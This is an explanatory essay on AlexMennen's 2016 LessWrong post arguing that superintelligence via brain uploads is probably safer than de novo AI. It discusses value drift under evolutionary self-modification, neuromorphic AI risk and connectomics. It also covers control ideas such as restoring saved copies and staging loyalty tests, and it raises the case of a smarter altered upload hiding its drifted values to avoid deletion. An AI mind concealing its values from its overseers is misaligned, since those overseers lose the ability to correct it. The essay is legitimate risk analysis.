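# AlexMennen's "Superintelligence via whole brain emulation": the risks of reaching superintelligence through uploads

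## What does the post argue, and is it for or against uploads?

"Superintelligence via whole brain emulation" is a short essay that AlexMennen posted on 17 August 2016 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and the risks of advanced AI. Whole brain emulation (WBE) means running a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that brain would. The running copy of the person is called an upload, or emulation. AlexMennen asks what would follow if uploads arrived before anyone had built human-level AI from scratch, and then made themselves more and more intelligent until they became superintelligences, minds far more intelligent than any human.

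The post is a qualified endorsement of uploads, though much of it covers what could go wrong. The uploads' values could shift as they changed themselves, the first volunteers could be reckless, and the research could help someone build a dangerous brain-inspired AI. AlexMennen grants that there are effects in both directions, but concludes in the last paragraph that developing uploads first "is probably safer than de novo AI" (AI that people design or train from scratch). This claim is only comparative, so someone could accept it and still think both routes are very dangerous.

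### Uploads and the other routes to human-level AI

Emulating a brain requires a scan of it, a model of how neurons and the synapses between them behave, and a computer powerful enough to run the two together. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew up a roadmap for the technology at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and later discussions still divide the work along similar lines. The scan records which neurons connect to which, through what synapses and how strongly. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a recent post on the same question, likens this to knowing the weights of an artificial neural network, the numbers that set how strongly its units influence one another. Because the scan is static, the emulator also needs rules for what each cell does when signals reach it.

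Nobody knows how much computing power emulating a brain would take. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on chip manufacturing and its effect on future technology, cites estimates from 10^18 to 10^43 operations per second. The estimates vary so much mostly because it is unclear how much biological detail a faithful copy needs. The fastest supercomputers reached the low end in 2022, but the high end is far beyond any foreseeable machine.

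Whole brain emulation does not require understanding why a brain is intelligent. One commenter under AlexMennen's post found this absurd, and compared it to replicating a working car perfectly without understanding how it works. The reply was that whoever builds an emulation needs to know how the brain's parts behave and connect, but not how intelligent behaviour arises from them. This matters because people could have working uploads and still be unable to tell which features of a brain make it clever and which make it kind.

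*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares the safety of three routes to human-level AI, all of which also figure in AlexMennen's argument. De novo AI, which includes today's large language models, is built from the ground up. Neuromorphic AI loosely follows the principles of the human brain without copying any one person. Whole brain emulation copies a particular person. The important difference for safety is where each kind of mind gets its goals. An upload starts with the goals of the person who was scanned. The makers of a de novo system have to give it goals somehow, and a neuromorphic system might have much of the brain's learning machinery without any person's conscience.

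The essay also takes for granted the idea of an intelligence explosion, a rapid growth in ability that occurs when each improved mind makes the next improvement. Writers on LessWrong often call a very fast one "FOOM". On this view, whether the explosion ends well depends on the resulting superintelligence's goals. AlexMennen calls a superintelligence whose goals match human values "Friendly AI", an older term.

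### The argument in order

An upload is software, so whoever runs it can make many copies, alter each one at random, keep those that score best on some test, and repeat. AlexMennen thinks this procedure, an evolutionary algorithm, would probably work on uploaded brains. If so, uploads could apply it to themselves, select for general intelligence, and set off an intelligence explosion.

The risk is value drift, an unintended change in what a mind cares about as its design changes. People who select for intelligence in a brain they barely understand cannot easily tell what else they are selecting for, and AlexMennen expects a careless attempt to produce an unfriendly superintelligence. But at some point the modified upload should become able to work out how to improve itself without much further drift, and it might do so before its values have changed too much.

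Two kinds of restraint would improve those odds. The uploads could leave long gaps between generations, so that each smarter generation has time to redesign the process and limit the drift. Or they could stop early, with minds that are somewhat smarter than humans and still recognisably humane, and have those minds work on Friendly AI from scratch. Both plans fail if a competitor doesn't show the same restraint. AlexMennen therefore thinks it safer for emulation technology to be heavily regulated or controlled by a monopoly than widely available, and expects people who worry more about bad actors than about accidents to disagree.

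The post's verdict seems to depend most on how uploads compare with de novo superintelligence. AlexMennen argues that a de novo superintelligence would have two overwhelmingly likely outcomes: the best achievable future if its makers align its goals with human ones, and extinction if they do not. An upload starts out with human values, and modification may corrupt them only in part. An intelligence explosion that begins with an upload is therefore much more likely to end somewhere in between, well short of the best future but much better than extinction. However, because human brains have a capacity for malice, AlexMennen thinks that starting with an upload also makes outcomes worse than extinction slightly more likely.

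A commenter disputed this point, calling modified uploads "much more likely" to produce something worse than extinction and doubting that a slight change in goals would mean a slight change in results. The commenter pictured a mind that still wants people around and keeps its sadism or love of power, but has lost its compassion. A reply in the thread argued that if a goal is lost, the damage grows with the power of the mind pursuing the rest. If only the weights of the goals shift, the damage may shrink with power, because a sufficiently capable mind might satisfy nearly all of its goals at once and have little need to trade one against another. So the hope for middling outcomes requires evolution to keep all of the brain's goals while changing their weights, and nobody in the exchange had evidence that it would. AlexMennen also gives no argument for treating de novo AI as all or nothing.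 If a de novo system could also end up with partly good values, much of the contrast with uploads disappears.

Early scanning will probably destroy the brain it reads, so volunteers will tend to be risk-takers. Evolving oneself means making many psychologically broken copies, so the people who do it will tend to be those who are not horrified by that. Neither trait usually goes with caution, although AlexMennen notes that enthusiasm for uploading currently goes along with concern about AI safety, which offsets this slightly. If hardware is plentiful, uploads could run much faster than biological humans and so monitor AI systems and the evolution of their own successors more closely.

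Finally, work towards uploads could also help people build neuromorphic AI, which AlexMennen considers "probably very unsafe" because nobody could formally verify it or give it explicit goals, and because it would lack the human goals an upload starts with. Uploads need both better brain scanning and better models of neurons, but AlexMennen thinks that only the neuron models are likely to help neuromorphic AI. The essay's one piece of practical advice is therefore that people who want to hasten uploads might work on scanning rather than neuron models.

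Even this advice applies only if it is safer to develop uploads first, there are tractable ways to speed the technology up, and the guess about scanning and neuron models is right. AlexMennen gives no probability for any of these conditions and does not say how much weight each risk carries in the final judgement.

### What others had said by 2016

AlexMennen begins by observing that most planning for AI risk assumed superintelligence would come from de novo AI before emulation became possible. Two books had nonetheless brought uploads to the attention of the same readers. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discussed emulation alongside AI as a path to superhuman minds, and KatjaGrace (2014) led a LessWrong discussion of that part of the book, *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, which drew well over a hundred comments. In 2016 the economist Robin Hanson published *The Age of Em*,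 a detailed forecast of a society of uploads, or "ems", which Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* introduced to a general audience. Hanson expected uploads to come before de novo AI, but he also expected people to make few deep changes to them during the em era. In AlexMennen's scenario uploads also come first, but they lead to the intelligence explosion that Hanson doubted.

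AlexMennen at first believed that nobody had analysed this combination, but later added to the post, in parentheses, "apparently I fail at literature searching". The correction was fair, because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published a book of a debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky over whether an intelligence explosion would be sudden, with chapters called "Emulations Go Foom" and "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff". Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* had also examined evolution among uploads, but focused on competition between groups of related copies, which would favour groups whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the whole. This competition doesn't depend on anyone altering a brain's design, so it could occur even in a world that had banned the experiments AlexMennen describes.

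The preference for uploads goes back at least to 2009. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon reports an informal poll of workshop participants at that year's Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The vast majority thought that emulation would allow a safer path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI of human level or above. Salamon considers three reasons why it might. People already know a good deal about human psychology, which would help them choose whom to upload and design suitable institutions for the uploads. Uploads that ran fast and in many copies could more easily monitor the less humanlike systems that came later. Fast uploads would also increase the amount of research thinking available relative to computing power, which would encourage AI designs based on theory rather than brute force.

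A show of hands at a conference of enthusiasts is weak evidence about the world, but it is more useful as evidence of opinion, because people on both sides of a well-known divide agreed. One participant in a post-Summit workshop recalled that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, who disagreed about much else, both hoped uploads would come first. The exceptions were people who were building AGI themselves and not working on making it friendly.

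The workshop that followed the 2011 Summit gave seemingly opposite advice. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, a LessWrong thread about the workshop's report, quotes the report's "current collective best guess" that humanity "should not accelerate WBE-related tech". Timing was the tiebreaker, because the group reasoned that a push on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner, leaving less time to prepare and so lowering the chance of a good result. The report acknowledged many shortcomings in how it had gathered its experts' opinions.

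People can wish for uploads to come first and still decline to hurry them. An insider who summed up the post-Summit workshops wrote that "literally everyone" wished uploads could come before AGI, but nobody could see how to reach them without getting unfriendly neuromorphic AI on the way. Faithful uploads would have been welcome, but the easier technologies that lead up to them were a worry.

The same report gave roughly a 14% chance of a "win" if de novo AI came first, and two commenters in the thread thought even that optimistic. If the best future counts as 1 and extinction as 0, and de novo AI yields one or the other, as AlexMennen supposes, then its expected value is 0.14. An upload route that reliably led to a future only a fifth as good as the best would score 0.2 and come out ahead. But if one time in ten it led to something as bad as the best future is good, scoring −1, its expected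 value would fall to 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1, or 0.08, which is below that of de novo AI. These numbers are invented apart from the 14%, which was itself a rough guess, but they show that uploads could still be "probably safer" with a lot of value drift, though not with much risk of malice.

Commenters in the same thread also disagreed about how much uploads would help. One view was that uploads could spend thousands of subjective years on Friendly AI, while biological researchers might have fifty to eighty. The objection was that careless AI developers would get the same extra years, so the cautious side's odds of winning the race might not improve unless it controlled most of the uploads. The reply was that if Friendly AI is much harder than AGI, its supporters need a huge lead in resources to win before uploads exist, but perhaps only a narrow one to win control of the uploads. A group that controlled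 them would also have little reason to rush into building AGI and could take time to think.

Others saw uploads themselves as a hazard. *Slowing Moore's Law* describes emulations as "frequently regarded as being potentially highly untrustworthy and dangerous", though it also calls their desirability contentious. It treats emulation as mainly a hardware problem and de novo AI as more dependent on algorithms and mathematical insight. If so, a government that feared uploads could delay them relative to de novo AI by regulating the few factories that make advanced chips.

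AlexMennen aims to influence the order in which technologies arrive by targeting a specific part of emulation technology. The 2011 workshop had judged emulation technology as a whole, although one commenter in the thread guessed that some projects in the field would contribute little to neuromorphic AI. In 2016 AlexMennen proposed brain scanning as a candidate.

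## Can an upload be made smarter without losing its values?

The evolutionary algorithm in AlexMennen's post is a kind of selective breeding. Experimenters might make a thousand copies of one upload and alter each slightly at random, perhaps by strengthening one class of synapse or changing how many receptors a type of cell carries. They would test the copies on hard problems and make the next thousand from the best one, without needing to know why its change helped. Salamon put the idea as "if evolution can try variations, so can we" in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman.

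Shulman had described much the same loop in 2010, with alterations that would mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. He expected most of them to leave the copies cognitively impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make them more productive. Testing would probably take most of the time, because the obvious way to find out whether a mind has become better at hard problems is to let it work on some. On hardware running at a thousand times human speed, a test that lasted a year for the upload would take less than nine hours for everyone outside.

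The loop selects for ability, because that is what the test measures. Suppose one alteration improves a copy's memory, and another helps a copy concentrate by making it lose interest in other people. If both raise the score equally, the loop is equally likely to keep either, and the experimenters cannot tell from the score which one it kept.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls the general form of this worry the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that a mind could have almost any ultimate aim, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. This is a claim about which minds are possible, so it doesn't show that intelligence and values easily vary independently in a human brain. But it does mean that an upload's rising score doesn't guarantee that its values are intact.

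Drugs give some idea of how intelligence and values could be linked. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, pointed out that the mathematician Paul Erdős took amphetamines while he worked, and that uploads could get the same benefits without building up tolerance or damaging their health. But scientists can also change whether voles form lasting pair bonds by manipulating chemicals such as oxytocin, and the reader suggested that an employer might block the same response in uploads to get more work out of them. The reader also argued that even mild drugs can change how people treat one another. The reply was that much of economics still describes people who take amphetamines. That may be true of wages and prices, but AlexMennen is worried about what an altered mind would do once it was far more powerful than everyone else.

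### Would random changes ever help?

In the comments, AlexMennen summarised Hanson's objection from memory as saying that brains are fragile to random changes and people understand them too poorly to choose useful non-random ones, so any change is likely to do harm. AlexMennen replied that brains seem surprisingly resilient, since many people function with damaged or deformed brains, some even with a whole hemisphere removed. AlexMennen also said that electrical stimulation can already improve performance at narrow tasks.

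Hanson's own writings are less absolute than the summary. He expects some changes to help, but doubts that they would add up to a redesigned mind. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he says people will not be able to reorganise ems usefully "beyond a limited set of tweaks", but he forecasts em wages by assuming a time when 1,000 useful tweaks exist. He also allows that ems might expand or shrink particular regions of their brains. Six years earlier, he had expected investors to "select among trillions of ways to tweak each em", in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The next step in evolution?* (2010).

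One reason is that Hanson thinks of the brain as very old software. In a June 2016 mailing-list exchange, *Critical take on The Age of Em*, he compared it to decades-old "spaghetti code" that survives only as object code, which machines can run, without the source code that programmers can read. His correspondent replied that brains are modular and that whoever runs an em can inspect the state of every cell. Hanson answered that brains aren't known to be more modular than ordinary software.

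Hanson's other reason is that brains, like cities and ecosystems, are systems in which "architecture matters less than a mass of capable detail", as he writes in a passage of his book reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016). If so, uploads would improve through many small changes, and no single discovery would transform them. This is a better argument against a sudden intelligence explosion than against gradual breeding. After talking to Hanson about it, AlexMennen reported that Hanson was not very confident that evolutionary algorithms would fail to raise ems' intelligence much, but doubted that the result would dramatically change em society.

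AlexMennen's evidence about brain damage is also weaker than it first appears. A brain that still works after an injury shows that many changes are survivable, but not that any would improve it. In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson attributes this resilience to spare capacity, since the brain may contain so many mental tools that it can do most tasks in many different ways. He guesses that, for many jobs, an em could lose 50% to 90% of its brain modules before its performance suffered much. Spare capacity would explain how some people manage with one hemisphere, but it doesn't imply that anyone could easily make them smarter.

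The same post, however, contains a better argument for AlexMennen's side than AlexMennen gave. Hanson describes a toy problem in which a random search wires up logic gates to turn four inputs into four outputs. Four gates are enough to produce every mapping, but a search limited to four gates gets stuck. With sixteen gates it succeeds, because many wirings do the same job. The search can move between these equivalent wirings without lowering its score until it reaches one that a single change can improve. If brains have this kind of redundancy, blind search might work on them too. But a change that doesn't affect the test score may still affect values, and the search would accumulate such changes unnoticed.

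James D. Miller observes in *Singularity Rising* that people usually keep thinking normally through blows, parasites and changes of temperature, but that moving a brain into software might introduce alterations "that evolution never had a chance to protect us against". Miller was writing about copying errors, but random edits raise the same problem. Still, evolution did not prepare brains for the surgical removal of a hemisphere either, so AlexMennen's most dramatic example holds up fairly well against this objection. Electrical stimulation is the only example that improves performance, and only in narrow domains, whereas the algorithm has to find gains in general intelligence.

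The changes might not stay random for long. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* is a discussion thread whose author expects emulations to be very easy to improve. It points out that engineers could make any simulated neuron fire at will, set the number of receptors on any cell, and run billions of experiments cheaply, so they would soon learn much more about which structures do what. This is a serious reply to Hanson's point about old code, since a programmer who can rerun a program billions of times can learn a lot without its source code. The experiments could also help protect an upload's values if engineers learned which structures support them. But the author expects the same tools to let engineers rewire what an upload finds pleasant or painful, and describes the forecast of rapid improvement as an instinct for others to test.

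### How ability and drift could add up

An invented example shows how Hanson could be right about most changes and AlexMennen right about the method. Suppose the effects of random changes on ability follow a bell curve, and the average change lowers ability by 3 standard deviations (a measure of how much the effects vary between changes). Only about one altered copy in 740 would then be better than the original. On average, the best of 100 copies would still be about 0.5 standard deviations worse than the original, but the best of 1,000 would be about 0.24 better. Ten generations of 1,000 copies would therefore add about 2.4 standard deviations, provided that useful changes did not become rarer.

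Suppose each change also shifts the upload's values, typically by one unit, on a scale from concern for others to indifference. If these shifts are unrelated to ability, they partly cancel out. After ten generations they typically add up to about 3.2 units (the square root of ten) in either direction.

The result is worse if indifference is even weakly correlated with ability. The best of 1,000 copies is about 3.24 standard deviations above the average altered copy in ability. With a correlation of 0.2, the winner's values move on average 0.2 × 3.24, or about 0.65 units, towards indifference. This shift repeats each generation, so after ten generations it adds up to about 6.5 units, on top of the random wandering. After a hundred generations it would be about 65 units, compared with about 10 from random wandering.

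A correlation of 0.2 is weak and accounts for only 4% of the variation between copies. Experimenters could detect it clearly in a sample of 1,000 if they had a reliable measure of values, but they may not have one. The algorithm doesn't determine the direction of the push, which could also be towards greater concern for others if that happened to be correlated with ability.

Checking values before choosing a winner would help, but it would leave fewer candidates. Suppose the experimenters kept only the tenth of the copies whose values had moved least, and value shifts were unrelated to ability. Their 1,000 copies would shrink to 100 candidates, and the average gain of 0.24 would become a loss of 0.5. They would need 10,000 copies to restore the original gain.

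Larger generations have another advantage in this model. The best of a million copies would gain nearly 1.9 standard deviations in one generation, so two generations of that size would beat ten of the smaller ones, with a push of about 2 units instead of 6.5. But the experimenters would have to make two million copies, nearly all of them impaired. The calculation also depends on the bell curve holding for extremely rare changes, and nobody has any data on those.

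### Long generations and stopping early

How far an upload's values drift before it learns to improve itself safely depends on how many generations that takes. In the example, the push would be about 3 units after five generations and about 13 after twenty. Nobody knows whether five or twenty is closer to the real number of generations, or how many units would be too many.

Long gaps between generations help only if competitors allow the delay and the altered minds can recognise drift in themselves. Most importantly, this remedy assumes that a drifted mind still wants to prevent further drift. There is some reason to expect this, since almost any goal is more likely to be achieved if one's successors share it. But the mind would be protecting the values it has by then. If the fifth generation has lost some of its compassion, a perfect method for preserving its values will pass that loss on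 to later generations. To undo the damage, the fifth generation would have to believe that the original person's values should override its own, and drift could weaken that belief too.

Selection might produce stable values without anyone planning it, though not necessarily humane ones. *Re: Uploads and betrayal*, a mailing-list message on how uploads might evolve, predicts that selection will first favour creatures that do not change their values at random, and then creatures whose values lead them to reproduce more.

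A saved copy of the original upload is a more dependable point of comparison. Salamon notes that an upload whose outlook has shifted could simply "reboot from disk", and Shulman proposes testing copies' loyalties by staging situations and observing their software directly. Restarting works well against changes that come from experience but less well against alterations, because if a single alteration made the upload both smarter and colder, going back to the saved copy removes both effects. The original could judge its successors, but they would be more intelligent than it is, and a successor that expected to be deleted for having the wrong values would have a motive to hide them.

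Hanson's reply to Shulman, the Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*, argues that values may not separate easily from the other parts of a large mind, and that finding and removing differences in values could take a lot of resources. He also thinks evolution and culture have already fitted people well for loyal teams, so pushing loyalty further might reduce something else, such as mental agility. Hanson was discussing large groups of copies, not a single line of altered ones. If the point carries over, though, experimenters would have to give up some ability in each generation to keep the upload's original values, as they do in the example when they screen the copies.

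The post's other remedy is to stop the breeding early and have the uploads design Friendly AI. This works only if the uploads are willing to stop, a modest increase in intelligence is enough for the design work, and that work is easier than continuing the breeding safely. A commenter suggested that designing Friendly AI might need intelligence far above the human level. AlexMennen replied that humans have invented so much that they could probably build most things that are possible to build, given enough time and attention.

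If AlexMennen is right about that, it is less clear why anyone should alter the uploads. Unaltered uploads on fast hardware would have plenty of time. Salamon calculates that at a thousand times human speed, a four-year lead over a rival becomes four thousand years of work. Hanson expects uploads to become too inflexible to compete within a few subjective centuries, so no single mind could do all of that work, but younger saved copies could take over and read what the older ones had written. Breeding is worth its risks only if Friendly AI requires better minds rather than just more thinking time, or if hardware is too slow to provide that time.

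The same commenter suggested selecting embryos for intelligence and uploading the adults they became, as a gentler way to start with better minds. The selected genes would already have had to produce a working person, so there would be far fewer broken minds. AlexMennen agreed that the risks were much lower but expected smaller gains. The commenter also worried that greater intelligence might not bring better judgement. AlexMennen thought more intelligence was still unlikely to hurt. However, the plan to stop early depends on the uploads having the judgement to recognise when to stop.

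### How bad would partly corrupted values be?

One commenter feared that altered uploads would keep their sadism or love of power and lose their compassion, but gave one example of a middling future. In the story *Friendship is Optimal*, an AI turns everyone into virtual ponies under its control but otherwise satisfies their values, because its programmer gave it the goal of satisfying human values within a game. The commenter thought evolution would almost never produce such a mind.

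AlexMennen replied that reweighting a mind's goals can do less damage than deleting one, which is correct for some goals. Suppose a mind gives equal weight to two goals, each with steeply diminishing returns, and half of the mind's resources would satisfy either one to 99%. If the weights shift from 50/50 to 60/40, the mind moves a little over 2% of its resources to the favoured goal, and the other is still satisfied to about 98.8%. With twice the resources, the less favoured goal would fall only about 0.01% short of full satisfaction, which supports AlexMennen's claim that greater power makes the shift less harmful.

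The reply fails when two goals compete for one resource and each extra unit is worth as much as the last. A mind with weights of 51/49 gets 0.51 from each unit it spends on the first goal and 0.49 from each unit it spends on the second, so it does best by spending everything on the first. The second goal gets nothing, just as if evolution had deleted it. A more powerful mind would have more resources but would still spend none of them on the second goal.

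People have goals of both kinds. Someone can have enough food or comfort, but a person who wants there to be as many happy lives as possible, or as many monuments to themselves, may always have a use for another galaxy. Selection might also favour the dangerous kind. In a footnote to *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) suggests that evolution among uploads should favour values that are roughly linear in wealth over the long term, up to nearly the total wealth of the world. He was describing uploads that compete to pay for more copies of themselves, so the argument applies less directly to a laboratory that selects for problem-solving, but it applies fully if the laboratory's uploads later have to compete in a market.

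Plentiful resources do not help when two goals directly conflict. The commenter found it "kind of ludicrous" to talk of satisfying empathy and sadism at the same time. AlexMennen answered that most pairs of goals are not directly opposed. That is probably true, but one opposed pair could be enough to make the future worse than extinction. If a person's compassion only slightly outweighs their cruelty, a small shift in the weights could let cruelty govern how they treat someone at their mercy.

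*The Age of Em* gives some reason to hope that drift would weaken or strengthen goals more often than it deleted them. Hanson thinks ems are unlikely to lose big human capacities completely and more likely to have weaker inclinations towards things like art, sex or parenting. He expects the features that support social interaction, and those that humans share with most mammals, to last longest. However, he was forecasting a working society in which ems need to get along with colleagues, and a copy that solves hard problems alone would not face the same disadvantage if it lost its fellow feeling.

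Another commenter thought even the worst case would be better than an AI that turned everything into paperclips, because at least one human mind would survive, and most humans dislike being alone and would create company. Someone replied that the survivor might alter itself until it was no longer human in any meaningful sense. A wish for company is also one of the traits in the first commenter's bad scenario, since a cruel mind that wants people around has a reason to keep them alive. If experimenters have to choose which kinds of drift to test for, they should therefore put the loss of compassion ahead of most others.

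## Would research on uploads produce unsafe brain-like AI first?

Screening altered uploads for good values would achieve little if research on uploads let someone build a more dangerous mind before the first upload existed. AlexMennen worries that neuromorphic AI could be that mind. A developer who knew how neurons process signals might build a machine that learns as well as a human but lacks an upload's human goals. Nobody could formally verify such a machine or give it explicit goals.

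Neuromorphic AI now shares those last two problems with its main alternative, large language models. These are de novo AI, but their makers cannot formally verify them either, and shape their behaviour through training instead of writing goals into them. So the worry depends more on whether brain science would make AI more powerful or bring powerful AI sooner.

To avoid this risk, AlexMennen proposed improving brain scanning but not the riskier neuron models. A commenter asked whether people could scan everything first and work out how neurons behave later. AlexMennen thought that might work fine, but there would be no upload until the neuron model was good enough. So the proposal postpones the dangerous research without avoiding it. But the scans would be ready when good neuron models arrived, leaving other developers less time to build neuromorphic AI before the first upload.

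Scanning has since made progress in small animals. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents a connectome, or map of which neurons connect to which, for a male fly's brain and central nervous system. Google, the HHMI Janelia research institute and their partners made the map. The field that makes such maps is called connectomics. Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome, now wants to use the technology across biology, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

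### Training AI on brain data

In 2020 a commenter under AlexMennen's post asked what research could improve brain imaging without also improving AI. Before anyone scans a whole human brain, researchers will have scanned many smaller pieces of brain, working up from insects to monkeys. The commenter expected AI developers to spend the decades before then training artificial networks on the data, a method the commenter called "brain imitation learning". The resulting systems would not be any specific person and would lack whatever safety an upload offers, but they would arrive years or decades before uploads.

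The commenter appears to have been Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who had made the same argument in *WBE and DRL* (2018). In one version of the method, researchers show a set of pictures to many people and record their brain activity. They then train one artificial network to respond to the pictures as each person's brain did, adjusting it slightly each time. The network is meant to learn the general method that all the brains share. Gwern thought this could produce human-level AI long before emulation did.

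The essay lists early attempts, such as using brain-wave recordings to help software classify music and eye movements to show it which parts of a scene matter. Gwern was surprised that these worked at all, but called the approach "highly marginal" compared with simply using bigger models and more data.

AlexMennen replied that evolution had fitted the brain's architecture to its particular neurons, so the architecture might be of little use with artificial neurons that behave differently. But AlexMennen conceded that training a system to imitate brain activity might get around this problem, and that the original post had not addressed this approach.

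The concession matters more for some kinds of scanning than for others. The experiments in Gwern's essay mostly used recordings of brain activity from living people, whereas a connectome is a map of wiring and contains no activity. Gwern assumed in the comment that wiring data would also be useful for training, but the essay's examples do not show this. Gwern was right that AI would advance far ahead of emulation, but developers achieved this mainly with larger models and more data, as the essay's comparison suggested they might. Imitating brains might still lead to further progress, but there is little evidence so far that AI needs it.

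### What a wiring map reveals

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2023 that better connectomics would probably make the arrival of human-level AI safer. In his theory, the cortex, the cerebellum and a few other regions run large learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem generate, among other things, innate drives such as hunger and the social instincts behind compassion. A developer who understood only the cortex could build a very capable learner without knowing how to make it care about anyone. Byrnes therefore wants scientists to understand the hypothalamus and brainstem first, ideally long before the cortex.

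Byrnes thinks a wiring map would help with that order. Most connections in an adult cortex come from learning, like the weights of a trained network, and give only indirect evidence of the algorithm that produced them. The cortex is also fairly uniform, so a small sample reveals much of its design, and researchers already have good samples. The MICrONS dataset, for example, covers about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with more than 500 million synapses and recordings from more than 70,000 neurons. He expects a map of the whole brain to add little to what such samples show about the cortex's design.

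The hypothalamus and brainstem are much less uniform. Byrnes describes a few thousand groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as keeping track of loneliness, and estimates that laboratories carefully characterise about ten of them a year. At that rate, characterising them all would take centuries. A connectome could show researchers which groups to study first, though it would not explain what the groups do.

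Byrnes and AlexMennen both favour scanning, but for different reasons. AlexMennen hoped it would give neuromorphic AI no help, while Byrnes hopes it will help people make such AI kind, which would be worth having even if nobody ever built an upload. Byrnes's argument is more vulnerable in one respect, because it works only if his theory of where human kindness comes from is roughly right and engineers can reproduce the relevant circuits in a machine. He also suspects that human social drives differ in important ways from those of chimpanzees, so maps of animal brains might not be enough.

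Byrnes expects brain-like AI to be possible before uploads, but early scanning could also shorten the gap. If human connectomes were already on a hard drive when scientists worked out the brain's algorithms, uploads might follow soon after. With good secrecy and luck, he thinks there could be a few years when uploads existed but other brain-like AI did not.

### Emulating a brain without understanding it

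If people can emulate a brain without understanding why it is intelligent, as AlexMennen assumes, building uploads need not teach them how to build neuromorphic AI. Hanson defends a similar view in *The Age of Em*. He expects the brain's signals to be largely isolated from the many other physical processes in a cell, because brains evolved to process signals reliably. Engineers have already used this kind of isolation to make artificial ears and eyes.

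Byrnes disagrees, and gives his evidence in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). One example concerns the cells that release the hormone oxytocin in synchronised pulses while a mother nurses. Researchers knew exactly what behaviour they wanted to reproduce, and the cells were unusually easy to study, but it still took about twenty years after the key experiments to build a model that reproduced the pulses. In the model, the cells release chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals.

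In another example, an animal becomes ill a few hours after trying a new food and learns to avoid it. The new taste starts two molecular processes in certain neurons, one of which winds down after three hours and the other after eight. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depended only on the last few seconds would collect data that made no sense. Scientists have also struggled for decades to explain a circuit of about thirty neurons in the lobster, even with a complete wiring diagram.

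These cases show that building a brain from the bottom up is much harder than connecting standard parts. They do not quite show that the builders would have to understand intelligence, since the oxytocin model required knowledge of a few odd mechanisms but no theory of thought. But Byrnes also points out that when a simulated brain fails to behave like the real one, someone who doesn't know what a part is for can't easily tell whether the error matters or what measurement is missing. Fixing thousands of such errors would probably teach the builders a great deal about how brains work.

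The safest upload Byrnes can imagine is an unreadable program that runs one intelligent, kind person and usually breaks when anyone changes it. An upload made from well-understood parts would be easier to alter, and someone might give it ten times as much cortex or replace its drives with a desire to raise a company's share price. But if a few random changes could improve even the unreadable program, AlexMennen's evolutionary algorithm would undermine its safety, and ignorance about the brain would be less of a safeguard than Byrnes hopes.

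A commenter on Byrnes's post described a method that a workshop group including Gwern had discussed and that would avoid most of the neuroscience. Researchers would record mice with cameras and sensors in a laboratory, then train a network to control a simulated mouse until it behaved like the real ones. A second network would learn to predict the first network's settings from brain scans. This is close to brain imitation learning, but its goal is an upload, so the same technique could lead to either an upload or a brain-like AI.

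### The 2026 case against emulation research

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen made the broadest version of the objection in a 2026 LessWrong essay. He thinks a true human upload could help save humanity from AI and would be worth its own risks. But he thinks research towards one is harmful by default, because any project that came close would first produce partial brain emulations. He uses that term for working models of some part or aspect of a brain that fall short of a whole person, and for the tools for making them. An accurate long-term model of a single neuron could count.

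He argues that progress will come piece by piece, because the brain's many features differ greatly in how hard they are to measure and model. Some of the early pieces will help a computer think without making it humane. AI developers will train those pieces further and build more capable systems. In his view, solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad, and a project is far more likely to stall in that range than to finish.

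The conclusion depends heavily on the odds of finishing. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a project has a 50% chance of producing useful partial emulations and a 5% chance overall of going on to produce a true upload. The partial results come first even when the project succeeds, so their harm occurs ten times as often as the benefit, and the upload would have to do more than ten times as much good as the partial results did harm. If half of the projects that got partway went on to finish, it would only have to do more than twice as much. Benson-Tilsen values a true upload so highly that even the tenfold requirement might be met, so his case also depends on the partial results speeding up dangerous AI substantially.

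AlexMennen considers two ways to avoid the partial results and rejects both. A single secret project could do all the work before anything leaked, but he thinks this would be too difficult in practice. A project could also try to copy the brain exactly without extracting general knowledge from it. He expects this to fail, though he admits he gives little argument for that, and adds that a team able to copy a whole brain could copy a useful piece of one.

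The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which Benson-Tilsen quotes, says that recordings of every cell in a working human brain will probably never be available. Developers could use machine learning to fill in what they couldn't measure, training the unknown parts until the whole system performed well. But it is easier to train a system to be useful than to make it human in the ways that matter, so the result might behave like a person for thirty seconds and then gradually diverge as its artificial learning rules took over. If Benson-Tilsen is right, an upload might lack human values even before anyone tried to make it smarter, which would seriously weaken AlexMennen's case.

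Some partial successes could still be useful. One commenter expected researchers to produce snapshots that imitate a person for a limited time, and gave a more than 20% chance that an organised group of six-month snapshots could save the world within five years. Benson-Tilsen thought thirty seconds would be far too short, but that five or ten hours might be enough and a month probably would be. This slightly weakens his claim that everything short of a complete upload is harmful, although he also thought a six-month snapshot would be about as hard to make as a nearly permanent one.

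### Who would use the partial results?

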